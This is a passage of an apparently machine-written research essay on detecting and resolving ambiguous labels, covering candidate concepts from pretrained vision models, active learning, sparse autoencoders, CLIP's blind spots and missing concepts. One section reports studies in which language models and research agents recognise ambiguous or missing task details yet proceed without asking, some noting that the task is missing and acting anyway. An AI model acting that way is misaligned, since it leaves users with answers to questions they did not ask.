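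Other concepts have no short name, or none that the model recognizes. Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* that a bird expert's phrase such as "crested head pattern" may not work well as a prompt for CLIP (a later section covers errors in CLIP's scores). A doctor may sort scans reliably without being able to say what distinguishes them. In such cases a list of phrases will contain only approximations, as "tattoo" was for surgical ink. Showing the best-matching pictures next to each phrase can help a person notice that the phrase is only approximate.

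## Does a list of candidates make ambiguity practical to detect and resolve?

Once someone has a list of candidate concepts, a short program can check whether the labels are ambiguous and decide what to ask:

1. Apply every candidate to the labeled examples and keep those that fit, allowing for an occasional labeling mistake.
2. Apply the remaining candidates to a pool of unlabeled inputs. If they agree on all of them, the ambiguity does not matter for inputs like these.
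3. Otherwise, find an input that divides the candidates as evenly as possible and ask a person to label it.
4. Discard the candidates that gave the other answer, and repeat until the remaining ones agree on the whole pool.

If every question halves the list, five answers are enough to reduce 32 candidates to one, and doubling the list adds only one question. DivDis does roughly this with its small set of heads, selecting for labeling the inputs where they disagree most.

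### Choosing the question

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, proved that an even split is best when all candidates are equally likely. If a question divides n candidates into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the expected remaining uncertainty, in bits, is

Σ (nₐ/n) log₂ nₐ,

which is smallest when the groups are the same size. For 32 candidates the uncertainty starts at 5 bits. A 16–16 split lowers it to 4, but a 1–31 split lowers it only to 4.8. If every picture in the pool fit just one candidate, a user would need 16 or 17 questions on average. The figure of five answers therefore assumes a pool with pictures that combine about half of the candidate properties.

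Kobalczyk and colleagues used this result to help language models ask better questions in a guessing game. The model listed 20 animals that fit the answers so far and proposed five yes-or-no questions, and a program chose the question that split the 20 most evenly. The model reached the right animal sooner this way than when it chose the question itself. The advantage was much smaller for the stronger of the two models tested, so current models may not benefit. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities did clearly worse than treating all 20 as equally likely, which is a reason for caution about using a pretrained model's probabilities to rank candidate concepts.

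An even split is not always informative, because candidates can also be split over a picture that is simply hard to judge. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate these cases. They divide the uncertainty of a prediction into three parts: what would disappear if the user's intention were known (specification uncertainty), what would remain even then, and what comes from the model's own lack of knowledge. Suppose "tank" and "sunny" are equally likely to be the intended concept, and leave the third part aside:

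| Picture | "Yes" probability if "tank" | "Yes" probability if "sunny" | Total uncertainty | Specification uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a tank under clouds | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Possible tank in hazy light | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Clear view of a tank in hazy light | 1 | 0.5 | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |

A single classifier that averaged the two concepts would give 50% for both of the first two pictures. Only the first is worth asking about, and a program needs separate candidates to distinguish the two.

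Vashurin and colleagues tested the idea on text, using generated clarifications of each question to represent what the user might have meant. Specification uncertainty detected questions with missing information with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, though an ordinary measure of total uncertainty did nearly as well (0.73 to 0.78). On questions that were ambiguous as originally written, specification uncertainty reached only 0.60 to 0.67, but the ordinary measure was no better than chance.

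The procedure also relies on correct answers. If a labeler gets 5% of answers wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in five answers is 23%, and one mistake can eliminate the intended concept. The risk may be higher for pictures that a program selects, because the examples a classifier is least sure about may also be the hardest for people to label, as Uy (2026) points out in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*. In Uy's tests on three tabular datasets, with noise rates of up to 30%, asking about uncertain examples was still at least as good on average as asking about random ones. However, those classifiers learned from many labels at once, so a mistake did not rule anything out permanently. A list can have the same protection if an answer that contradicts a candidate lowers its weight instead of deleting it. With a 5% error rate, the weight should fall by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19 relative to candidates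 that match the answer, and a later answer can restore it.

### The cost of combinations

A dictionary of 16,384 SAE features is easy to scan, but the intended concept may be a combination, such as "tank and snow". The table assumes a computer that checks a billion combinations per second against ten labels, five positive and five negative. The last column shows how many "and" combinations would fit all ten labels by luck if each feature were active on a random half of pictures.

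| Features combined | Number of combinations | Time to check | Accidental matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | far less than a second | 16 |
| 2 | 134 million | 0.1 seconds | 31,000 |
| 3 | 7 × 10^11 | 12 minutes | 11 million |
| 4 | 3 × 10^15 | 35 days | 2 billion |

A person can read a list of 16 candidates but not one of 31,000, although about 15 questions would still narrow the longer list to one candidate if each question split the remaining candidates evenly. With triples, the search is slower and the number of questions rises to about 23. The method therefore gets gradually less practical as the list grows, and people first lose the ability to look over the list and notice that something is wrong with it.

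Most real features are active on far fewer than half of pictures, which makes "and" concepts easier to list but doesn't help with "or" concepts. For "tank and snow" to fit the labels, both features must be active on every positive example. A program can first find the features that pass this test, then combine only those. If 30 pass, there are just 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. For "tank or truck", each feature only has to be inactive on every negative example. A feature that is active on 10% of pictures passes that test 59% of the time, which leaves about 9,700 features and 47 million pairs. Concepts with alternatives, like Yudkowsky's "sunny or warm" tennis days, therefore take much more computation to list than concepts with several requirements.

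### Asking without a list

Older methods of active learning, in which a program chooses the examples for people to label, need no list at all. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, ran the main experiment on whether they can resolve ambiguity. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a small labeled set, had it classify a pool of unlabeled examples, obtained labels for those it was least confident about, and repeated the process. This is called uncertainty sampling. They compared it with labeling random examples from the same pool:

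| Dataset | Task | Gain in accuracy, in points | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | kind of bird | 11 | 5 times |
| iWildCam | species in wildlife camera photos | 9 | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson | whether a photo shows a person | 2 | 1.6 times |
| Amazon | star rating of a review | 1 | 1.3 times |

On Waterbirds, the program selected birds on mismatched backgrounds for labeling far more often than their share of the pool would predict, although it was given no indication that backgrounds mattered. It also oversampled the rarer combinations in Treeperson, where most people appear with buildings and most photos without people show trees. Its advantage over random labeling on Waterbirds grew as mismatched pictures became rarer. Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling did no better than random labeling and sometimes did worse.

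Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes birds and backgrounds easier to separate with a linear head, but their measurement supports this only weakly. A head that had to name both the bird and the background was right 40% of the time with pretrained features and 31% without them. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The method also failed to beat random labeling on tissue samples and satellite images, which look very different from the photographs used in pretraining.

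These results seem to conflict with Arbital's warning that a learner which has settled on brightness will ask only about brightness. But Arbital's imagined learner invents its own pixel patterns, whereas Tamkin and colleagues' program had to choose from real photographs. A real photograph of medium brightness may well contain a tank, in which case the answer "yes" counts against the brightness rule. The warning still applies if the pool contains no such photograph because, as Tamkin and colleagues note, a model cannot ask about examples that do not exist.

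It can also apply when one concept dominates the classifier. In the sixteen-object example, the head that received color more strongly than shape scored red circles almost as high as red squares. In real pictures, ordinary variation could easily hide such a small drop in confidence. Separate "red" and "square" candidates would disagree outright about red circles. Arbital's own suggestion is to block the concept the learner has found and see whether it can learn another from the same labels, which is close to what D-BAT and ACE later did.

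More recent work confirms that uncertainty sampling can find the right examples to label, but shows that a classifier may not learn much from them. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labeled examples and added 500 in batches of 100. On Dominoes, three ways of choosing examples found mismatched pictures 30% to 54% of the time, compared with 3.6% for random choice. Yet after training on the added examples, the classifiers were only about 41% accurate on mismatched test pictures, compared with 25% for random choice.

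Chew and Wang blame dilution, because a batch of 100 answers makes up about 2% of the training loss when it joins 4,500 older labels, and a large network can memorize those answers without changing its general rule. They keep the new answers separate, and each training step favors weights for which learning from the old labels would also improve predictions on the new ones. This raised accuracy on mismatched pictures by up to 27.8 points on Dominoes and 29.9 on Waterbirds. A list of candidates avoids dilution more simply, because one reliable answer that contradicts a candidate counts against it no matter how many earlier labels the candidate fits.

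With frozen features, the best way to choose which examples to ask about varies. Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*, trained linear heads on features from DINOv2, a vision model. On a dataset with 100 classes, labeling 100 pictures near the centers of clusters gave the first classifier 72.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for 100 random pictures. By the eighth round, accuracy was 88.3% when they chose pictures with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, 86.4% when they chose at random, and 85.3% when they used Tamkin and colleagues' main rule. (With only two classes, the smallest-gap rule and Tamkin and colleagues' rule are identical.) Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, likewise found no single best rule across ten text tasks with frozen language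 model embeddings. Both studies measured general accuracy, so neither shows how well these rules find disagreements between concepts.

The closest test of using a full list of candidates to choose questions involves small decision trees. *REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish et al., 2026) lists every tree in the Rashomon set, gives more weight to those that fit better, and asks about the examples where the trees disagree. This method learned faster than using a group of randomly varied models, particularly when the labels were moderately noisy. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with named concepts from a pretrained vision model.

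### Would a capable model ask by itself?

Tests of language models provide some evidence on Christiano's view that the main obstacle is motivating a system to ask, rather than enabling it to notice the ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so just 5% of the time or thereabouts. Adding relevant passages made them ask even less.

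This looks like the gap between ability and motivation that Christiano described. However, many of the models also labeled clear questions as ambiguous, so their apparent recognition of ambiguity may partly be a tendency to answer "ambiguous". All ten models are much less capable than current models.

Newer systems have a similar problem. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as dates, places and technical terms from research questions and gave them to three AI research agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing, and when they did, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. Their citations supported their claims about as well as with the full questions, but their reports answered the original questions less well. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the whole task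 description with "xxxx", and agents often kept acting. Some of them wrote that the task was missing and then acted anyway, which is hard to explain as a lack of ability.

A model's ability still matters in other cases. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which contain the competing readings, from incomplete requests, which may give no sign of what is missing. The tank photographs show sunshine in every positive example, so a capable model has enough information to suspect that the label means "sunny". But nothing in them indicates whether the labeler also wants to count tanks in museums.

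A program that runs the four steps at the start of this section prompts the user for clarification whenever its candidates disagree, so it doesn't rely on a model's tendency to request clarification. But the model must still supply the rival concepts, and Richter and Papadakis found that coding models often gave the same wrong interpretation even when sampled many times.

### Answering in words

Labeling a picture gives at most one bit of information, while a sentence can rule out a concept directly. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, built a tool that lets people correct an image classifier this way:

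1. The tool shows pictures from one class, with those the classifier got right on one side and those it got wrong on the other.
2. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."
3. CLIP sorts the pictures by how well they match the phrase, and the tool shows how well this separates the errors from the correct answers. The user can then try other phrases.
4. The program divides the training pictures of that class in the same way and retrains the last layer to minimize the larger of the two groups' losses, so that it cannot do well on one group at the other's expense.

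Twenty-six people without special training used it, spending an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. Worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Ordinary training, classes balanced | 48.6% | 65.8% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| Last-layer retraining with background or gender labels | 78.7% | 90.6% |

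The participants' figures are somewhat inflated because they use each person's best-performing phrase, which a real user could not identify without labels for the groups. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. Still, a few minutes of typing gave much of the benefit of labeling every picture's background. Lee and colleagues used the tool themselves on ImageNet and found 31 kinds of picture that a standard classifier often got wrong, such as sliding doors on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on these from 21.1% to 28.7%.

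Like Bias-to-Text, the tool needs mistakes to analyze, and fully confounded data may not provide any. With a list of candidates, the same screen could show pictures on which two candidates disagree, and the user could describe the difference or say which candidate is right.

The blank in the sentence also lets people describe problems that no one had listed. On CelebA, besides the known problem with gender, participants typed phrases about bleached and darker blond hair, and the classifiers did often get those wrong. A listing method needs a "none of these" answer for the same reason.

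Without that option, the halving procedure can hide that the intended concept is missing from the list. If five questions split 32 candidates perfectly, each of the 32 possible sequences of answers leaves one candidate. Someone whose concept was never on the list will therefore still end up with one candidate, and none of their answers will look inconsistent. A program can guard against this by testing the remaining candidate on more pictures. If that candidate and the intended concept agree on only half of all pictures, five random checks will expose the error 97% of the time. If they agree on 90% of pictures, five checks will expose it 41% of the time, and it takes 22 checks to expose it 90% of the time. A person who reads the candidate's name, or looks at the pictures it accepts, may be able to reject it immediately.

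### When nobody can answer

Sometimes a system must act before anyone can answer. Armstrong suggests that it could then look for an action acceptable under every candidate. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the goal could be "get the coin" or "reach the right-hand end". If the coin is somewhere else, a system can collect it and then go to the end.

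When the candidates compete for resources, Armstrong proposes maximizing the sum of the logarithms of their scores, log R₁ + log R₂. Suppose R₁ measures how happy people are, R₂ measures videos of happy people, and videos take a tenth of the resources to produce. If a share x of resources goes to people and the rest to videos, the plain sum x + 10(1 − x) is highest at x = 0, which puts everything into videos. The sum of logarithms, log x + log(10(1 − x)), is highest at x = ½, because the factor of ten adds only a constant. This wastes half the resources but gives the other half to the intended goal. With 32 competing candidates, the intended goal would get about 3%, so this kind of caution works only with a short list.

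Removing accidental matches from the list is as important for a classifier that answers only when all its candidates agree as it is for asking questions. If each candidate independently labels half of all inputs positive, the classifier answers on 50% of inputs with two candidates, about 6% with five, and 0.2% with ten.

The cautious action depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In the X-ray example, the candidates were "collapsed lung" and "chest drain". The most urgent patient may have a collapsed lung but no drain, because nobody has treated them yet. A rule that raises an alarm only when both candidates apply would miss this patient, but a rule that sends the X-ray to a doctor when either applies would not. Neither rule helps if the intended concept is missing from the list. If the only candidates for the tank photographs are "sunny" and "bright", neither applies to a tank under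 clouds, and the system will treat "no tank" as a safe answer.

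## What happens when the pretrained model lacks the intended concept?

A method that takes its candidates from a frozen network can use only what the network's embeddings record. If two inputs have the same embedding, every classifier built on that embedding gives them the same answer, whether it is a linear head, an SAE feature or another deep network. If the embeddings are merely close, a linear head still has trouble separating them, because its scores obey

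|score(x) − score(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

The scores a head gives two pictures can differ by at most the length of its weight vector times the distance between the pictures' embeddings. For example, if embeddings have length 1 and two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.99, they are 0.14 apart. To score one picture at +1 and the other at −1, a head needs a weight vector of length at least 14. With the regularized loss from the discussion of Rashomon sets and λ = 0.1, weights that large add a penalty of 10, while a head whose weights are all zero has a total loss of 0.5. Training would therefore give the two pictures nearly the same score. A smaller λ allows larger weights, but larger weights also magnify accidental differences in lighting or cropping.

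### A missing concept gives no warning

In the sixteen-object example, "red" and "square" both fit the four labels. Suppose the pretrained model records color, size and texture but not shape. Each circle then has the same embedding as the square of the same color, size and texture, so the sixteen objects have only eight distinct embeddings. Of the six single-attribute rules that remain, only "red" fits the labels. With no second candidate to compare it with, the program reports that the labels are unambiguous.

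If the labeler meant "square", this classifier is wrong about eight of the twelve unlabeled objects. More labels for red squares and blue circles would not reveal the error, since "red" gets all of them right. A label for a red circle would, but a program that requests labels only when its candidates disagree would not request one. The labels are as ambiguous as they were with the full inventory, and the program finds no disagreement only because the model lacks "square".

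Pretrained vision models rarely lack something as basic as shape. More often, some part of the system has the concept and the listing method cannot get at it. The consequences depend on where the concept gets lost:

| What goes wrong | Effect on the list of candidates |
|---|---|
| The network does not encode the concept | No method that relies on this network can list it |
| Parts of the network encode it, but the final embedding or similarity score loses it | Linear heads and CLIP-scored phrases miss it, though a method that reads other features may find it |
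| The network encodes it, but the model's answers ignore it | Descriptions in words omit it, though a linear head or an SAE may find it |
| The model mixes it with something that usually accompanies it | Its name may be on the list, but the candidate partly follows the companion |

### Pictures that CLIP embeds almost identically

In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues collected pairs of pictures that CLIP embeds almost identically but DINOv2, a vision-only model, embeds far apart. People easily see a difference between the pictures in each pair. The researchers called these CLIP-blind pairs and used them to build a benchmark called MMVP. If a labeler's positive and negative examples differed only in the way such a pair does, no linear head on CLIP's final embedding could separate them reliably.

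Some errors on these pictures arise after the vision encoder, so a wrong answer does not prove that the encoder's output lacks the information. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on CLIP's patch embeddings and used it to examine mistakes by LLaVA-Next-8B, a vision-language model. One picture in MMVP, a benchmark built to expose the limits of vision encoders, shows a cup in a gloved hand. Asked whether the cup was on a surface or on a hand, the model answered "on a surface", although SAE features for knitted gloves were active. When the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten", the model answered correctly.

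To show that a network does not encode a concept, a user would have to rule out every way of reading the concept from every layer, and a failed linear head rules out only one. In practice, the user can say that the concept is missing from a particular embedding, which is enough to explain why a method based on that embedding cannot list it.

### Concepts that the final embedding loses

A picture of a red car beside a black ball contains the same objects and colors as a picture of a black car beside a red ball. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that a CLIP-style embedding cannot distinguish them if it also does its basic job well:

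1. A picture of a car and a ball should be close to "car" and "ball" and far from everything else. The best position for its embedding is midway between the two, along their sum.
2. A red car should still be close to "car", so its embedding is mostly the car vector plus a small amount of the vector for "red".
3. If red is no more typical of cars than of balls, that amount is the same for both objects.

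The two pictures then have the same embedding, a weighted sum of car, ball, red and black. If the intended concept is "red car", the pictures need different labels, which no classifier on this embedding can give them. Kang and colleagues prove that similar conflicts arise for spatial relations and negation.

The second step is the weakest. It assumes that coloring an object moves its embedding exactly toward the word for the color. Kang and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though they argue that the result survives random deviations from it. A real network could deviate systematically, with a direction it uses for "red car" but not for "red ball". CLIP did beat chance on some of their tests, which suggests that the loss is only partial.

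CLIP's embeddings of individual image patches still contained much of the lost information. Kang and colleagues computed the similarity between every patch and every word in a caption, then trained a small network on about 20,000 examples to judge from this grid of similarities whether the caption was right. They did not change CLIP.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP score | Grid of patches and words | Chance |
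|---|---|---|---|
| Which object has which attribute (CLEVR-bind) | 20.2% | 39.9% | 25% |
| Which object has which color (NCD) | 63.1% | 95.7% | 50% |
| Where objects are (WhatsUp) | 30.5% | 63.7% | 25% |
| Where objects are (COCO) | 48.9% | 72.4% | 50% |
| What is absent (NegBench, COCO pictures) | 41.5% | 48.6% | 25% |

Part of the gain came from replacing the text embeddings of words such as "left of" with fixed patterns that the small network could learn to recognize. The position results still require the patches to preserve where things are.

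Zaazou and Thomas found that CLIP embeds a scene roughly as the sum of an object and a background, which makes "bird" and "water" easy to list separately. But a sum does not record which property belongs to which object. A user whose labels might mean "red car" can get "red" and "car" from CLIP's final embedding, but combining them will also accept a black car beside a red ball.

CLIP has similar trouble with logical relations when it scores whole phrases. In one example from *Logic Unseen* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a caption described running children, "including the boy on the left". Replacing the children with robots and the boy with a girl lowered CLIP's score by 6.41 points. Changing "including" to "except", which makes the caption false, raised the score by 0.85. On everyday images with four captions to choose from, two versions of CLIP picked the right one 37% and 39% of the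 time, compared with 96% for people.

This matters less for listing than those scores suggest. A program can use CLIP to check for "spatula" and "pan" separately and then apply the "and" or "or" itself, as the visual program search described earlier does. A method that screens a large vocabulary of whole phrases doesn't separate them this way, so it could rank "a spatula or a pan" above "a spatula and a pan" when only the second fits the labels.

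### Concepts that the model's answers ignore

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often a model that answers wrongly still represents the correct answer internally. They asked two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each patch of the object, they used the language model's output layer to rank words and checked whether the correct one, such as "yellow", ranked above the other colors. A small classifier combined the results from all layers. Together with a check that the model had located the object, it distinguished correct attributes from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

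By this measure, LLaVA had encoded the evidence it needed in 84.4% of its errors, and Qwen in 70.0%. The classifier can produce false positives, so Veikherman and colleagues also added noise to each object and measured how often the classifier still detected evidence. Treating that rate as a cautious estimate of the false positive rate gave lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

They then increased the model's attention to the object, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifier had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. The difference supports their interpretation, but most errors remained in both groups, and the method requires someone to mark the object first. Both models are small and much less capable than current ones, and color, material and shape are easier to encode than most concepts a labeler might have in mind.

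Other studies of open models suggest the same. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three models on twelve benchmarks and found that evidence for the right answer was readable from intermediate layers but had little effect on the output until the last layers. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) trained linear heads on the vision encoders of six models to tell altered pictures from originals. On pictures where the models' answers were least sensitive to the alteration, the heads' accuracy was 66 to 71 percentage points higher than the rate at which the answers changed. Detecting that a picture has changed is easier than identifying what changed, so this gap probably overstates how much useful information the models didn't use in their answers.

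The most relevant case for listing concepts is an optical illusion, which can look like a duck or a rabbit, that Lim and colleagues showed to LLaVA-Next-8B. The model described only a duck, although SAE features for rabbits were also active. When the researchers switched off the duck features and strengthened the rabbit ones, the model described a rabbit. It had encoded both readings but described only the dominant one. A description of ambiguous training pictures could omit a candidate concept in the same way. Lim and colleagues chose this example by hand, so it shows that the failure can happen but doesn't establish how often.

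A user who asks a model for possible meanings and gets only one should also fit the model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to the labels. This takes little computation and does not depend on the meanings listed in its answer.

### Concepts tangled with their usual companions

A bicycle usually has handlebars, so a model can learn to predict handlebars whenever it detects a bicycle. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether CLIP's scores for the parts of an object depend on those parts being in the picture. It compares pictures of one class where a part is visible, pictures of the same class where it isn't, and pictures of another class that never has the part.

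| Pictures | Part visible | Same class, part absent | Other class, part absent | How often pictures without the part scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| Monuments (MonumAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The last column compares pictures of the same class, where guessing would give 50%. The scores clearly depended on the class and hardly at all on whether the part was visible. If someone sorted bird photographs by whether the beak was visible, "beak" would score about the same in both groups and would not make the list. But it might make the list if they sorted the photographs by species, even when no beak was visible.

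A pretrained model's scores for named concepts can carry information about the background, even when none of the concepts mention it. In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) described each Waterbirds picture by its CLIP scores for 112 attributes of birds. A classifier given only these scores identified the background correctly 72.8% of the time. With yes-or-no attributes from a model trained on human annotations, its accuracy was 53.0%, close to chance. Kim and colleagues point out that continuous scores can carry more stray information than yes-or-no values, so CLIP's training is not the only possible cause.

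A person could choose a bird attribute from a list and get a classifier that partly relies on the water in the picture. Looking at the pictures a candidate accepts is a better check than reading its name, especially if some show the bird on land.

Current models have a similar weakness. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edited photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, and asked whether the part was visible. Nine vision-language models released in 2026 and tested that October answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the original photographs but only 40% to 70% of the edited ones. GPT-6.1 Sol got 47% of the edited photographs right, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 70%, and people got 98%.

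The question names the part, which might encourage a "yes", so Luo and colleagues also asked five of the models to list every part they could see. The lists included the removed part for 20% to 49% of the edited photographs. This error directly affects methods that find differences by captioning pictures. If the positive examples were bicycles missing their handlebars and the negative ones were intact bicycles, many captions would mention handlebars in both sets.

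In one open model, a linear head distinguished edited from original photographs better than the model's own answers did. The head may have been detecting traces of the editing, because heads that used an unrelated area of the picture did equally well. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model had encoded the missing part but failed to use it in its answers.

### How serious are perception errors in current models?

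*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, some with pictures. One asks how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but only about 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

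Each set of questions grew from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the error rates overstate how often models fail on ordinary pictures. The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate. It shows that perception is now the main weakness on easy questions and that more reasoning is unlikely to remove it, but it doesn't show whether a model failed to encode something or failed to use it.

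A single miss can remove a concept from the list of candidates, so consistency matters more than the single-try score. If a model recognizes a property in 97% of pictures and its errors are independent, it will get all ten labeled examples right 74% of the time. At 86% per picture, this falls to 22%.

### Finding a gap that nobody suspected

Drawing candidates from several models that were trained differently can expose a missing concept. If one model's features give "red" and another's give "square", the two candidates classify red circles differently, which reveals the ambiguity even if nobody suspected that the first model lacked shape. Only one of the models has to supply the intended concept for it to appear on the list, which is easier than getting most of them to be right.

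How well this works depends on whether the models have the same gaps, and the evidence is mixed. *HumanVQA* (2026) identified 518 questions about pictures that at least 85% of people answered correctly. Of eleven strong models, nine or more failed on only two of these questions, so for the other 516 at least three models were right. But in *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed on 461 of 2,876 perception questions in each of three runs, or 16%. (This was before the benchmark added GPT-6 Astra.)

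Different models' errors can be far from independent. In the missing-parts benchmark, all nine models failed on 73 of the 452 edited photographs. If their errors had been independent, at the rates Luo and colleagues measured, we would expect all nine to fail on fewer than one.

Merging lists also adds accidental matches, so eight inventories of the same size would produce about eight times as many as one.

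Another option is to search directly for things that one model distinguishes and another does not, as Tong and colleagues did with DINOv2 and CLIP. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, made a related comparison for image generators:

1. Train an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2's embeddings.
2. Take real photographs with captions, and have a generator produce a new image from each caption.
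3. Compare each feature's average activation on the real and the generated images, and flag the features with the largest differences.

Without anyone having to suggest concepts in advance, the comparison found that, across four generators, bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents appeared too rarely, and palm trees and wooden backgrounds too often. Such gaps are also a problem for the earlier proposal to generate the combinations missing from a confounded dataset. However, the comparison can find only concepts that DINOv2 represents and the SAE has learned.

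New labels provide evidence that does not come from any pretrained model. If the intended concept is missing, labeled pictures will eventually contradict every candidate, so an empty list is a sign that the model lacks the concept. In the object example, a single red circle labeled "no" eliminates "red" and leaves no candidates. Three conditions limit how useful this sign is.

The program has to make the random checks described in the previous section, and the pool must include pictures whose labels would differ between the missing concept and the remaining candidate.

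The inventory has to be limited enough for the labels to rule out every candidate. As shown earlier, if it has 16,384 features that are each active on half of all pictures, twenty labels will probably rule out every accidental match. A linear head on a full embedding can fit almost any labeling of a small dataset, so the labels would almost never rule out every possible head. A better test for a linear head is to record its prediction for each new picture before training on that picture's label. If its accuracy stays near chance as the labels accumulate, the features probably lack the concept or represent it poorly.

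Labeling mistakes can also eliminate every candidate. A program could keep candidates that contradict only one label, but after twenty labels, the expected number of the 16,384 features that match at least nineteen by luck is about 0.33, which is too high for a near-match to be convincing. After thirty labels, the expected number with at most one miss is 0.0005. It is usually quicker to ask the labeler to check the label that eliminated the last candidate.

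When the list is empty, a program can help locate the problem by finding the closest pair of embeddings with opposite labels. In the object example, the small plain red square and the small plain red circle have opposite labels but identical embeddings. If both labels are correct, no rule based on these features can fit both, and the user needs a different network. If the closest pair is far apart, the features may still contain the concept that the list left out, and a linear head trained on more labels may find it.

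### Filling a gap that someone has found

Other remedies require the user to know roughly what is missing. As described earlier, ordinary SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, give the example of a language-model SAE that had features for some neighborhoods of San Francisco but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. Making the dictionary large enough to cover everything could take billions of features, so they specialize an existing SAE instead:

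1. Collect a small set of seed texts about the subject.
2. Retrieve similar texts from the data used to train the language model.
3. Train the SAE further on those texts.

They can also change the training loss so that it emphasizes the texts the SAE reconstructs worst. If Lᵢ is the loss on text i, of N texts, they minimize

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(tLᵢ)]

instead of the average. For nine common texts with a loss of 1 and one rare text with a loss of 5, the average is 1.4, while this formula gives about 3.9 with t = 2. The rare text therefore has much more influence on what the SAE learns.

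An SAE specialized in physics had features for more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on general text. Muhamed and colleagues also tested the approach on a fully confounded dataset of short biographies, in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They specialized the SAEs using five biographies as seeds, then edited a profession classifier to remove the features most responsible for detecting gender. This raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5%. But they used balanced data to identify the features to remove, so they already knew that gender was the problem.

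Someone with ambiguous labels could search for pictures similar to the labeled ones without naming the missing concept. But a search based on ten pictures of tanks in sunny weather could return mostly more of the same, which would not help the SAE separate tanks from sunny weather.

If the problem is in the embedding and not the SAE, the network itself has to change. Zhou and colleagues trained CLIP further on captions containing logical relations, each accompanied by three wrong versions. The smaller CLIP model's accuracy rose from 39% to 82% on everyday images, but only from 17% to 34% on medical images. The same five language models wrote the wrong captions for both training and testing, so CLIP may partly have learned to recognize their style. The researchers also had to know in advance that logic was the weakness and choose nine types of relation to train on.

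Kirichenko and colleagues' CelebA results suggest that learning the missing features from the user's own labels takes a lot of data. If the labels are fully confounded, a network can fit them using the confounding feature and may not learn the missing ones.

Unlabeled pictures are a more promising source. Armstrong suggests that a learner can find separate features by observing what varies independently. Nobody has to name those features, so further training on a large unlabeled collection could teach the model a concept that nobody had noticed was missing. For the tank photographs, the collection would have to include tanks in different kinds of weather, and the user would then need to run the listing method again to see whether a second candidate appeared.

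## Would natural abstractions guarantee that the list is complete?

Testing can reveal that a pretrained model lacks a particular concept, but nobody can test for every concept a labeler might mean. A theory of which concepts learners acquire could help, such as the natural abstraction hypothesis, alignment researcher John Wentworth's name for the idea that the structure of the world leads many kinds of learner to the same high-level concepts. If any capable learner ends up with roughly the concepts people use, a good pretrained model should contain most of what a labeler could mean.

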